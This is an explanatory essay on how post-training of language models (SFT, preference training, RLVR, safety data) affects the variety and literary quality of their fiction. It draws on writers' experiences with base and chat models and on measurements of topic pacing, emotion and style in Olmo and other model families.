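# How alignment training affects the literary quality of fiction written by language models

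## What is alignment training, and what does it change about how a model writes a story?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a short word or part of a word. Developers make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant model, which answers questions and carries out requests. "Alignment training" is a looser name for post-training. Many writers and a fair number of researchers think it makes a model's fiction blander, more sentimental and less likely to turn dark. But post-training includes several kinds of training with different aims, and the complaint may be true of only some of them.

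### The base model

Next-token prediction teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on post-training, gives the usual example of a base model that, when asked for the capital of France, may reply with the same question about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question tends to follow another in its training text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the same behaviour in a real model. Llama 3.1 405B Base completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to write about an executive order, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, gave the president's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

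The beginner's guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that a base model also copies the patterns of its sources indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity. This is a defect for a company selling a help-desk tool, but a novelist might not see it as one, because the model also copies cruel and strange writing.

The two phases are no longer clearly separate. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate models for its Olmo 3 family, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a 100-billion-token stretch late in the base model's own training. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and comparing it with its assistant version may understate the effect of such text on its prose.

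### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. In the early recipes, people wrote most of the demonstrations, about ten thousand of them. Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's chat model, used about 2.15 million prompts, and other language models wrote many of the answers, so to a considerable extent it is imitating another assistant's prose. The team also replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1.

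Preference training comes next and rewards the answer that a judge prefers to another answer to the same request. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the language model's probabilities move further from where they started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

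Despite its name, RLHF doesn't always rely on human judgments. For most of its preference pairs, the Olmo 3 team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, and for others it had a GPT model do the judging. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, and says it produces the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" people now expect. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while a warmer one begins by agreeing that it sounds stressful. Raters would understandably want the warmer manner from an assistant, but a reader might not want it from the narrator of a ghost story.

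Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards an output that passes a program's check, for example when a sum matches the known answer, code passes its tests, or a reply has the number of paragraphs the user asked for. Developers also mix other tasks into the same stage. General chat supplied about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, and where a chat prompt had no reference answer, another language model graded the reply between 0 and 1. Stories enter this stage through the chat prompts. The logs of real conversations held so much role-play that the team capped each named character at ten appearances. Before the cap, the most common character was Natsuki, from the visual novel *Doki Doki Literature Club*, with 1,284 appearances.

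Safety training rewards a safe reply to a harmful request, often a refusal. Olmo 3 has no separate stage for safety training. According to counts from Ettinger and colleagues, prompts from three safety collections make up about 5 percent of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct and about 10 percent of its preference data. Their list of reinforcement learning data has no safety category.

Other developers order the training stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models do with what they know, describes Apertus 1.5 as going through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, and a final alignment stage, in that order. It also describes a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that the makers of the leading commercial models train in many rounds and have not released full details.

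### Four aims under one name

"Alignment" thus covers at least four aims: following instructions, pleasing raters, avoiding harm and solving checkable tasks. They do not move together. These are scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
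| AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge's preference in chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model's scores for following instructions and for safety are already near their final level. Preference training then raises the chat test score by 27 points. Reinforcement learning lowers it by ten but further improves the mathematics scores. No test in the suite measures fiction writing, so the team could have noticed a decline in the model's stories at any stage only through its informal "vibe tests".

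Different faults in a story may therefore have different causes in training. A plot that wraps up neatly at the requested 800 words may come from training to follow instructions. A narrator who consoles everyone seems more likely to come from preference training, and a poisoner who turns out to have poisoned nobody from safety data. These guesses need testing. Even RLVR, which seems remote from prose, might affect fiction. In Verma's small-scale runs, it raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. That is a kind of narrowing, though it was measured on tasks with right answers.

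The cleanest test is a same-family comparison, which compares a base model with post-trained versions of the same model, so that architecture and pretraining stay fixed. Researchers can compare every training stage only when developers release the model after each one, as they did for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus. Many other open-weight models are available only in their base and final versions, and the leading commercial assistants usually only in their final version.

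### Getting a story out of each kind of model

Suppose a base model receives only this invented opening: "The last ferry had gone by the time Ines reached the harbour, and the man in the ticket booth was counting his coins into a". The model continues the text from there. It may carry on the scene for pages, or it may break off into an author's biography or a reader's comment, because these follow stories on web pages. The writer steers the model by changing the preceding text, for instance by adding a title or a magazine's name.

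An assistant model receives a request, such as "Continue this story in about 800 words". Software wraps the request in markers that separate it from the reply, and the model writes the reply. The model was trained to write good responses to requests, and the story is one such response.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut human short stories off at 40, 60, 80 or 90 percent of their length and had base and assistant versions of Olmo models write the rest. The base model received only the story text. The assistant versions were also told to write as a fiction writer, keep the tone and style, and bring the story to its conclusion in roughly a given number of words. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations averaged 498 words and the final assistant's averaged 642, compared with 875 for the human originals. Because the prompts differed, Li and colleagues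 treat the step from base model to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a change of both training and interface, a caution that applies to any comparison of this sort.

Both kinds of model then choose words by sampling. Suppose that after "counting his coins into a" the model gives "tin" a probability of 60 percent, "bag" 30 and "sock" 10. The software draws one at random in those proportions, appends it and repeats. Before each draw, a setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, "tin" rises to 78 percent and "sock" falls to 2. At 2, "tin" falls to 47 percent and "sock" rises to 19. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1.2 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability.

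A higher temperature makes a model's text more surprising but can lower its quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) raised the temperature of an OLMo base model from 0.5 to 2 and found that novelty, a measure that counts both originality and quality, rose at first and then dropped as the text deteriorated. Raising the temperature may do little for an assistant model. The essayist Gwern Branwen asserts in *Generative AI mode collapse* that preference training makes temperature useless, because the model's output is much the same at every setting. "Useless" is probably too strong, but the effect could be very small. If training had pushed the probability of "tin" to 99.9 percent, a temperature of 2 would still leave it at about 96 percent.

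### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that alignment ruined a model's fiction may be making any of three claims. The first is that the stories are too similar. If the model is asked for the ferry story a hundred times, Ines meets the same kindly stranger in most of them. Researchers call it mode collapse when outputs cluster around a few typical answers although many good ones exist. The second claim is that a reader who sees just one of the stories finds it worse than what the base model would have written. The third is that the model avoids dark content. When the man in the booth is supposed to do something terrible, it either refuses to write the scene or makes it gentler without saying so.

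Any of these claims can be true without the others. A model could write one excellent story over and over, varied stories that are all poor, or good and varied stories in which nobody gets hurt. Branwen's page makes the first claim but the opposite of the second. According to the page, preference training often greatly improves the default output, and casual users miss the loss of variety because it shows only across many outputs.

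### How anyone tells whether a story is good

A program can at least estimate variety, but quality is harder to measure because a story has no correct answer to compare it with. Both *StoryAlign* (2026) and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) use this point to explain why the methods that worked for mathematics and code do not carry over to fiction. Lambert asked two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both results and invited the reader to say which was better. A program can confirm that a poem has twelve lines, but it has no correct answer to consult when deciding which poem is better.

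Researchers therefore fall back on judges, and the most direct method is to have them compare pairs of texts without knowing who or what wrote each one. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) showed 28 expert writers and 131 lay readers pairs of excerpts with the same content, one by a person and one by a model. The judges were not told which was which and had to give a reason for each choice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also used blind pairs, with graduates of creative writing programmes and general readers as judges.

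Judgments of literary quality depend heavily on who is reading, so any claim about quality should specify which readers judged it. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) sets out six earlier comparisons of human and AI writing. The AI won both comparisons judged by average readers, one of them against celebrated authors, but lost to professional writers in both comparisons judged by literary experts. Most of these studies compare a model with people, so they can show that an assistant writes well or badly, but not that post-training is the reason.

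Rubrics break the judgment into parts. One adapts the Torrance Tests, a standard measure of creativity, to score fiction on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among experts using it, 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and as low as 0.27 on some individual tests. AI judges, language models that score or rank the writing, are far cheaper than experts. On the Torrance rubric, scores from the models of a few years ago showed almost no correlation with expert opinion. Newer models do better on other criteria, though *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf judges underrate expert human prose compared with fluent machine prose.

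Statistical proxies can be computed without a judge. *GENIE* (2026) measures novelty across about 10,000 texts from 39 models, and Li and colleagues measure how evenly a story moves between topics, which emotions its sentences express and how widely its style ranges. Such measures take little effort to run, are repeatable, and are well suited to testing the claim about variety. They are much less informative about quality, since gibberish is also highly varied, and Li and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the quality of the stories they measured.

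## What do writers report when they compare base models with chat models?

The first people to complain that alignment training spoils fiction had written with language models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Writers who tried a model in those years usually got a base model, and many of them liked the later assistants less. Their accounts are useful for understanding what they miss, but are weaker evidence about the effects of training, because almost nobody compared two versions of the same model.

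### Writing with GPT-2 and GPT-3

The poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram began experimenting with language models in 2018. Stein (2024) reports in *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad* that Bertram found unexpected poetry in GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, and liked its "uncanny and poetic slippages". The article calls the model "ChatGPT-2", but it was not a chatbot. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. Gwern Branwen collected fiction and poems from it that June. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* (2023), Branwen asks why those pieces still read so well when GPT-4 is so much better than GPT-3 at programming.

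The novelist Vauhini Vara used GPT-3 to write "Ghosts", an essay about her sister's death that The Believer published in August 2021. She had found the subject unapproachable until then, according to Lit Hub's *Chatbot vs. Writer*. Vara wrote the opening of each of nine stories and the model continued it. She and her editor added paragraph breaks and shortened a few of the stories, but otherwise left the continuations as they were, including the inconsistencies and untruths. She noticed that the model wrote more candidly when her openings were more candid. In a later essay for *Wired*, she called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", close to the opposite of what she had wanted from GPT-3.

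The novelist Sheila Heti also lost a voice she liked, though it's much less clear why. In the summer of 2022 she created a chatbot named Alice on the platform Chai. RealClearBooks' *Behind the Essay* (2026) describes the early exchanges as "uncanny and idiosyncratic". Heti had just realised that they might be useful for her next book when Chai changed the code behind its chatbots. But Alice was a chatbot both before and after the change, so Heti's experience provides little evidence about base models.

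### janus and the story that kept ending early

The best-known comparison from this period is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a forum author who writes as janus. It compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. janus had written a lot of fiction with base models and was used to each new sample from the same opening going somewhere different.

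With text-davinci-002, janus tried to generate "greentexts", short anecdotes in the style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot. The narrator kept leaving when the story had barely started. When janus restarted from a later point, the model wrote almost the same scene, in which a Google employee was usually "disappointed" or "relieved". Answers to the question "are bugs real?" were just as uniform, and the model often gave its next token a probability above 99 percent. When janus rewrote part of an answer, the model usually accommodated the change and then returned to the same conclusion, once word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

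janus blamed RLHF, and the original title said so. Then several people told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus put a correction at the top of the post and published a separate one, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had in fact fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a supervised method. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in that model than in OpenAI's RLHF model, and some cases where RLHF models were less certain of their next word than base models were. janus's observations still stand, and janus points to other examples where RLHF does seem to produce the same fault. But the case that made "RLHF kills variety" a common belief was not a case of RLHF.

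Another problem with the comparison is that janus's models may have differed in pretraining as well as post-training. Based on OpenAI's overview of its models, a commenter in a forum discussion with Branwen understood text-davinci-002 to descend from a newer base model trained partly on code, not from davinci.

### ChatGPT's rhymes

In the same discussion, Branwen says he was excited by ChatGPT's verse at first, because the model could rhyme flawlessly for long stretches and the original davinci could not. After more poems, he saw that ChatGPT kept writing four-line stanzas with end-rhymes and a vaguely positive close. It was hard to get anything else out of it, even with explicit instructions and examples.

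Branwen quotes an experiment that supports this. In *Bits of Grass* (2023), Sawicki and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who did not write in rhymed quatrains. Even when the prompt contained 17 example poems, only about a quarter of the results avoided the rhymed, regular form. Branwen points out that the experiment did not include Claude or an earlier GPT-3 model.

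Another participant reported that Claude did not have this problem in poetry or prose, or had a much subtler version of it. Branwen agreed that Claude was very good at poetry and at imitating styles. Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse* also describes the look of Claude 2 and 3 outputs as less "revolting" than ChatGPT's. Because Claude is an assistant too, the compulsive rhyming probably came from something in OpenAI's post-training at the time, rather than from post-training in general.

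Others thought the models' writing had stopped improving. Public Seminar's *Who's Afraid of the Large Language Model* (2024) argues that the models have become far more powerful since GPT-3 without getting better at writing poetry.

### What writers said in 2026

All of those models are now obsolete, but writers still make the complaint. In Carrera, Gero and colleagues' *Making a Literary Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the poet and computer scientist Katy Gero says she is nostalgic for the early language models, which mixed up pronouns, wrote as if people ate lemons like apples, and would readily accept the premise that Picasso was king of the Antarctic. She finds today's models more capable but "more boring", and compares them to executive assistants. The essay attributes this partly to preference training, but also to choices about training data and guardrails, and above all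 to a few companies making those choices for everyone.

The novelist Christopher Sorrentino (2026), in *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, gives a much fuller account of working with both kinds of model. In 2022, while writing a novel that bored him, he started playing with InferKit, a tool that continued whatever text the user typed in. One paragraph it produced, in which the narrator worries in circles about how much a father knows, reminded him of Thomas Bernhard. He liked the non sequiturs and the "complete disregard for the relevant, the polite, and the reassuring". ChatGPT also made him laugh, but because it earnestly applied a beginner's clichés and mixed metaphors to premises like a frontier town that lives by making explosive lingerie.

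Sorrentino used GPT-2 to generate dialogue for his story "Housewife Studies", and one of the wives announced that she was not sorry for what she had done to Lance, a character he had not invented. He prompted for more, and Lance became an absent figure who affects the lives of at least four characters. While he was drafting another scene, GPT-2 introduced a sexual assault in a restroom, which he says he might have hesitated to imagine himself. He kept it and reworked it into a plot about spy cameras. The story is about twenty pages long, but his transcript with GPT-2 runs to more than eighty, and he still had to work on the structure, pacing and sentences himself.

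But Sorrentino has also used an assistant to write fiction. His story "Almost Infinite" began with a GPT-4 draft that sounded to him like a workshop student imitating Jonathan Franzen. He had the model rewrite it in about twenty versions in other styles, then chose eight and revised them line by line. The assistant needed a novelist to ask for these styles, but it produced a wide range of tones. The eight versions include a mock-academic text, a Hemingway pastiche and a set of anthropological field notes.

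The novelist Daniel Kehlmann, by contrast, rates today's models above the early ones. In The Yale Review's *AI and the Future of Writing* (2026), a roundtable held in April, he recalls flying to San Francisco in early 2020, before GPT-3, to write a story with a model that added a sentence after each of his. The story would run for two or three pages before the model froze or repeated itself, and the best result was "something close to mediocre". It amazed him then, but next to today's models he finds it "ridiculous", and he has asked his publisher to withdraw the small book he wrote about the experience. Kehlmann doesn't want any model to write for him, so he is judging the models' ability more than expressing his taste.

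Ayad Akhtar, a playwright on the same panel, does use assistants in his work. A bot wrote the end of the last speech in his play *McNeal*. He also remembers reading a television pilot that a producer had generated with GPT by April 2023. He found it the most compelling script he had read in a while, and it did things he did not know how to do as a writer. According to Deutsches Theater's *The Future Of Art*, he spent two years on the model for *McNeal* and had to work extremely hard to extract individual sentences, so throwing away most of the output is evidently not limited to base models.

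Some writers who have criticized assistants' prose still find uses for them. The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, thinks poorly of their prose, but she gave Claude a rubric based on her own taste and rates the resulting editor as highly as many human editors she has had. Branwen, who called the chatbots' writing awful, now works with them too. Branwen's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists several pieces from 2026 written with current assistants, and a brainstorming session for a comic, in which Claude 4.8 Opus beat four other models.

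Writers have said much less about large base models that anyone can download. The poet Nick Montfort, writing with Gero, recommends a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, but doesn't describe what he got from them. Branwen mentions that GPT-4's base version was very different from GPT-4, a nearly ideal comparison, but gives no samples from the base version there. So the warmest praise for base models is mostly about GPT-2 and GPT-3.

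### What else could explain the difference

Writers generally publish only the passages they chose to keep, though Branwen's GPT-3 page also includes random samples. Selection matters a great deal when one model's output varies more than the other's. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers score passages out of ten. The assistant's passages average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the base model's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve and we draw one passage from each model, the base model's is better about one time in six. If we draw twenty from each and keep the best, the base model's best passage averages about 7.7 and the assistant's about 6.9. A novelist who keeps the best of twenty drafts may therefore prefer the base model, even though a casual user who reads only the first draft would usually get a better one from the assistant.

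Comparing the best of twenty base model samples with the assistant's first reply is misleading. A base model could be slightly worse than the assistant on average, and no more varied, but still come out ahead. If its samples averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of twenty would average 6.4, above the assistant's average of 6.

Branwen argues that dull output from ChatGPT sets only a lower bound on what the underlying model can do, since a sample can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This is correct, but it also applies to the chat model, because a dull answer to a lazy request doesn't show what that model would write for Sorrentino.

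People often put little effort into their requests to chat models. Vara, a professional novelist, gave GPT-3 openings she had written about the worst event of her life, while people commonly judge ChatGPT by its response to a one-line instruction. janus found that the prompt could change how a single model behaved. Questions and instructions were very likely to cause mode collapse in text-davinci-002, while some other prompts produced continuations nearly as varied as a base model's. Chat products may also contain instructions that the user never sees. Branwen suspects that ChatGPT's included one against imitating living authors, which would make the model look worse at pastiche than it was.

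Differences in model size and age are harder to correct for. GPT-2 differs from GPT-4 in nearly everything, not only post-training. Much of what Gero misses seems to come from early models' limited knowledge of the world. A large modern base model has learned from enough text that people don't bite into lemons, so it would have lost that charm even without alignment training. It might still write well about a world made of clocks, but probably only if the opening set that world up. Kehlmann and Gero reach opposite verdicts on early and current models because Kehlmann wanted a coherent story and Gero wanted strangeness, but neither comparison can isolate the effect of post-training.

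Nostalgia may also explain some of what these writers report, and Gero admits to it. They first used the early models when any coherent paragraph from a machine was astonishing, and Kehlmann used his as a party trick. But nostalgia can't explain everything, because Sorrentino kept using GPT-2 alongside the current ChatGPT and so was comparing their output directly rather than from memory. He once asked GPT-4 to write like GPT-2.

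### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would compare the base and chat versions of the same recent model, with no hidden instructions added to either. Both would continue the same literary opening to the same length. This slightly favours the base model, which was trained only to continue text, so in a second round a skilled writer should prompt each model in whatever way suits it, with equal time for both. Each model should run at the temperature that works best for it.

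The number of samples from each model must also be equal, and one person should choose the best from each set without knowing which model wrote it. Hiding the source matters even for experts. Vara could not always tell her own voice from a model's imitation, as she discussed in Lit Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*. Readers would then judge both the chosen passages and a few random ones from each set, because the two results could easily favor different models. None of these writers ran such a test. Li and colleagues came closer with their Olmo comparison, but they did not use matched prompts or have readers judge the passages.

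## What do measurements on versions of the same model show?

Researchers had evidence that preference training narrows a model's output before anyone tested this on literary fiction. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, credit Kirk and colleagues with finding in 2024 that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, both when it answers one request repeatedly and when it answers different requests. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a similar trend in OLMo 2 7B on general prompts, with variety falling at every step from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. This loss of variety matters more in fiction than in a task like summarizing a news article, because different endings to the same story ought to differ.

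In their story-completion experiment, Li and colleagues had four versions of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model finish human-written stories: the base model, and the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The stories were 3,023 short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 from Tell Me a Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced from set prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a free site where anyone can publish without an editor. Each version wrote five endings from each of the four cut-off points, which makes about 60,000 per version for *The New Yorker* alone. Li and colleagues compared these endings with the human author's own.

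### How evenly a story moves

Li and colleagues measured how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic. They used a program that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences about similar things. The distance between the lists for two neighbouring sentences is the size of the story's step from one to the next. A story's score is the standard deviation of its steps divided by their average. A story with four steps of 1.1 scores zero, while one with three steps of 0.9 followed by one of 1.7 has the same average step but scores about a third. A high score means that the story stays on one thing for a while and then jumps.

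On *The New Yorker* stories, the human endings scored 0.104 on average. The base model's scored 8 percent lower, the SFT model's 15 percent lower, and the DPO and RLVR models' both 22 percent lower. The final model's steps were slightly longer than the human ones on average, but they varied less in size. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each ending 200 times to see how much of the unevenness came from their order. The human endings were 0.023 more uneven than their shuffled versions, while the final model's were only 0.005 more uneven.

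Li and colleagues call the difference splicing versus bridging. In one story, friends are singing in a pub, and the human ending jumps straight to election day. The final model stays in the pub while the friends plan a street dance. In another story, a snorkeller is floating happily. In the human ending, a bell calls everyone to lunch and the trip is over. In the model's version, a shadow slides along the sand, the snorkeller freezes, and the suspense builds steadily.

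The snorkelling story also shows that the measure leaves out some of what readers value in an ending. The human ending scores 0.42 and the model's 0.11, a very large gap, but the human one closes with "I'll always remember my time exploring the sea", and many readers would prefer the model's ending with the shadow.

How the base model compares also depends on how much of the story is left to write. With 60 percent of a *New Yorker* story left, it scored 0.106, nearly the same as the human authors' 0.107, while the final model scored 0.083. With 10 percent left, the base model scored 0.075 and the final model 0.078, so the base model was, if anything, more even. Li and colleagues call the effect stable across cuts, which is true of the gap between the final model and the human authors but not of the gap between the final model and the base model. Short endings may explain why that second gap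 changes, because the base model wrote far fewer sentences than the others and a score based on only a few steps is unreliable.

### Anger, curiosity and neutral narration

For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence one of 28 labels, which Li and colleagues grouped into families. Conflict covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. Surprise and curiosity share a family with confusion and realization. These are the main shares for *The New Yorker* stories, in percent of sentences:

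| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth and affection | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

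By the end of training, conflict was well under half the human level, and nearly half of all sentences were neutral. The final model's stories lack anger and curiosity, but they contain slightly more fear and sadness than the human authors' stories, and slightly less warmth. So they are not especially cheerful or, judged sentence by sentence, especially sentimental. However, a classifier that labels one sentence at a time would miss a consoling ending.

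The classifier assigned only 66 percent of test sentences to the correct one of four groups (conflict, surprise and curiosity, neutral, and everything else). Li and colleagues argue that the true gap between human and machine text is probably larger than the measured one, because the classifier makes the same mistakes on both, which hides some of the difference.

That argument may not hold for the base model's 47 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that the web contains a lot of emotionally charged writing, which the base model learned to imitate. If so, the excess conflict should appear in all three collections, but it doesn't. On Tell Me a Story, conflict made up 12 percent of the base model's sentences and 11 percent of the human writers', and on StoryStar the two were about equal. The base model's *New Yorker* endings averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human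 endings, which suggests run-on or broken text. A temperature of 1.2 could easily produce such text in a base model, and a classifier's labels for it may be very unreliable.

The comparison between the SFT and DPO versions is more reliable, because both had the same prompt and wrote endings of similar length. From SFT to DPO, surprise and curiosity fell by almost half, and neutral narration rose by eight points. Conflict was already low in the SFT version.

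Li and colleagues repeated the test on only the base and final versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell in every model on every collection. On *The New Yorker*, it fell from 68 to 39 percent in Qwen, from 68 to 35 in Llama and from 55 to 33 in Gemma. They count this as the same flattening, but the matching human endings scored 41, 37 and 33. The human figures differ because the models did not all cover the same stories. Post-training therefore brought these three models within two points of the human level on *The New Yorker*, and they stayed above it on the other two collections. Olmo was the only model that ended well below the human level.

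The topic steps also became more even in all three models, though Gemma's figure on *The New Yorker* fell only from 0.096 to 0.095.

### Style across stories

To measure style, Li and colleagues used another program, which represents how a sentence is written as numbers and is designed to ignore what the sentence is about. They averaged these numbers over each ending and measured how much the averages varied between stories. On *The New Yorker*, the base model's variance was six times that of the human authors. It fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and to about half the human level after DPO and RLVR.

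The figure of six depends heavily on the method. It dropped to 2.5 when Li and colleagues used the same number of sentences from every ending. They also gave the unchanged base model the continuation instruction as plain text before the story. On the stories used for this check, its variance fell from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the SFT model. The instruction alone therefore produced most of the drop that had seemed to come from SFT. The base versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma already varied less than half as much as the human authors. The evidence that base models vary more than human authors until post-training reins them in comes from one model given only the opening of a *New Yorker* story.

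The evidence for reduced variance is stronger for the later training stages. The DPO and RLVR versions had only about half the variance of the base model with the instruction added. Li and colleagues also compared the five endings that each version wrote for the same opening, which avoids comparing one model with hundreds of authors. Variance among the five was 0.83 of the base level after SFT and 0.37 after DPO. Those two versions received the same prompt, so preference training must have cut the variance by more than half. RLVR raised it slightly, to 0.43.

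Results for the models other than Olmo are mixed. Post-training reduced the variance between Gemma's stories on all three collections, and on *The New Yorker* it fell from 0.47 of the human level to 0.09. In Llama, the variance rose slightly on *The New Yorker* and substantially on Tell Me a Story.

In some models, most of the loss of variety happens at SFT rather than DPO. Karouzos and colleagues had smaller Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion parameters, write 16 stories for each writing prompt, and estimated how many distinct stories there were among the 16. The figure was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for both Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think, a version trained to reason before it answers. Averaged over 15 tasks, most of them not fiction, Think lost 62 percent of its variety at SFT and only 4 percent at DPO, while Instruct lost 38 percent and 23 percent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute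 the difference to the data, because Think's SFT examples came from two other models and Instruct's from a wider range.

Think's wording became more varied even as its stories grew more alike, so counting distinct phrases would have wrongly suggested that the stories had become more varied too. Despite any loss of variety, an AI judge preferred the stories from both trained models to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

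### Three collections, one style

Of the three collections of human writing, the *New Yorker* stories use far more conflict, surprise and curiosity than the two amateur collections, and their style is easy to tell apart. Most of these differences disappear from Olmo's endings to the stories after post-training. Li and colleagues measured the stylistic distance between sets of sentences, where zero means the sets are indistinguishable. The largest distance between any two collections was 0.61 for the human endings and 0.01 for the final model's. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed between collections by up to 18 percentage points for the human endings and 3 for the final model's.

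This happened despite the instruction to keep each story's tone and style. A user who gave the final model one story from *The New Yorker* and one from StoryStar would get two endings in much the same style.

That style is closer to amateur fiction than to *The New Yorker*. Over all of post-training, Olmo's distance from the human *New Yorker* style roughly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.52, while its distance from Tell Me a Story shrank from 0.09 to 0.02. Someone who compared the model only with Tell Me a Story would therefore have concluded that post-training made its style more human.

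### Is the change only good editing?

Li and colleagues themselves raise the objection that post-training might do some of what an editor does, such as cutting excess emotion, smoothing out erratic transitions and making a style consistent. On this view, post-training makes a base model's uncontrolled writing more disciplined, and "flattening" is too harsh a word for it.

They reply, for one thing, that the final model overshoots, ending up more muted than human writing and further from it than the base model was. Their own figures support this only in part. The base model was 27 percentage points above the human share of conflict, and the final model is 12 points below it, which is closer. Surprise and curiosity also end up closer, and neutral narration ends up about as far away as it began. Measured as ratios, conflict and surprise end up slightly further away, but neutral narration ends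 up closer. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma, emotion hardly overshoots at all.

Their other reply, which is much better, is that post-training moved the models' style away from that of stories in *The New Yorker* in all four model families. Professional editors have already worked on those stories, so if post-training resembled professional editing, it should have moved the style towards them.

This rules out the idea that post-training imitates *The New Yorker*'s editors, but perhaps not the idea that it imitates editors in general. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one magazine's style is not the style of all literary fiction. An editor of light commercial fiction might be happy with a steady pace, a plain style and fewer quarrels.

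West and Potts had people rate poems from base and aligned models, but nobody has done the same for these endings, so we don't know whether readers would be happy with them.

### How predictable the next sentence is

Another way to measure flatness is to use a model's own probabilities. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. The less likely the word, the higher its surprisal.

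In the ticket booth example, the model gives a 60 percent probability to the man counting his coins into a "tin", 30 percent to a "bag" and 10 percent to a "sock". With natural logarithms, the surprise scores of the three words are 0.5, 1.2 and 2.3. If the model picks its word at random according to these probabilities, its choices have an average score of 0.9. If the human author wrote "sock", that word is about 2.6 times as surprising to the model as its own choices are on average. If training then shifts the probabilities to 80, 15 and 5 percent, the average falls to 0.6, the score for "sock" rises to 3.0, and the ratio rises to nearly 5.

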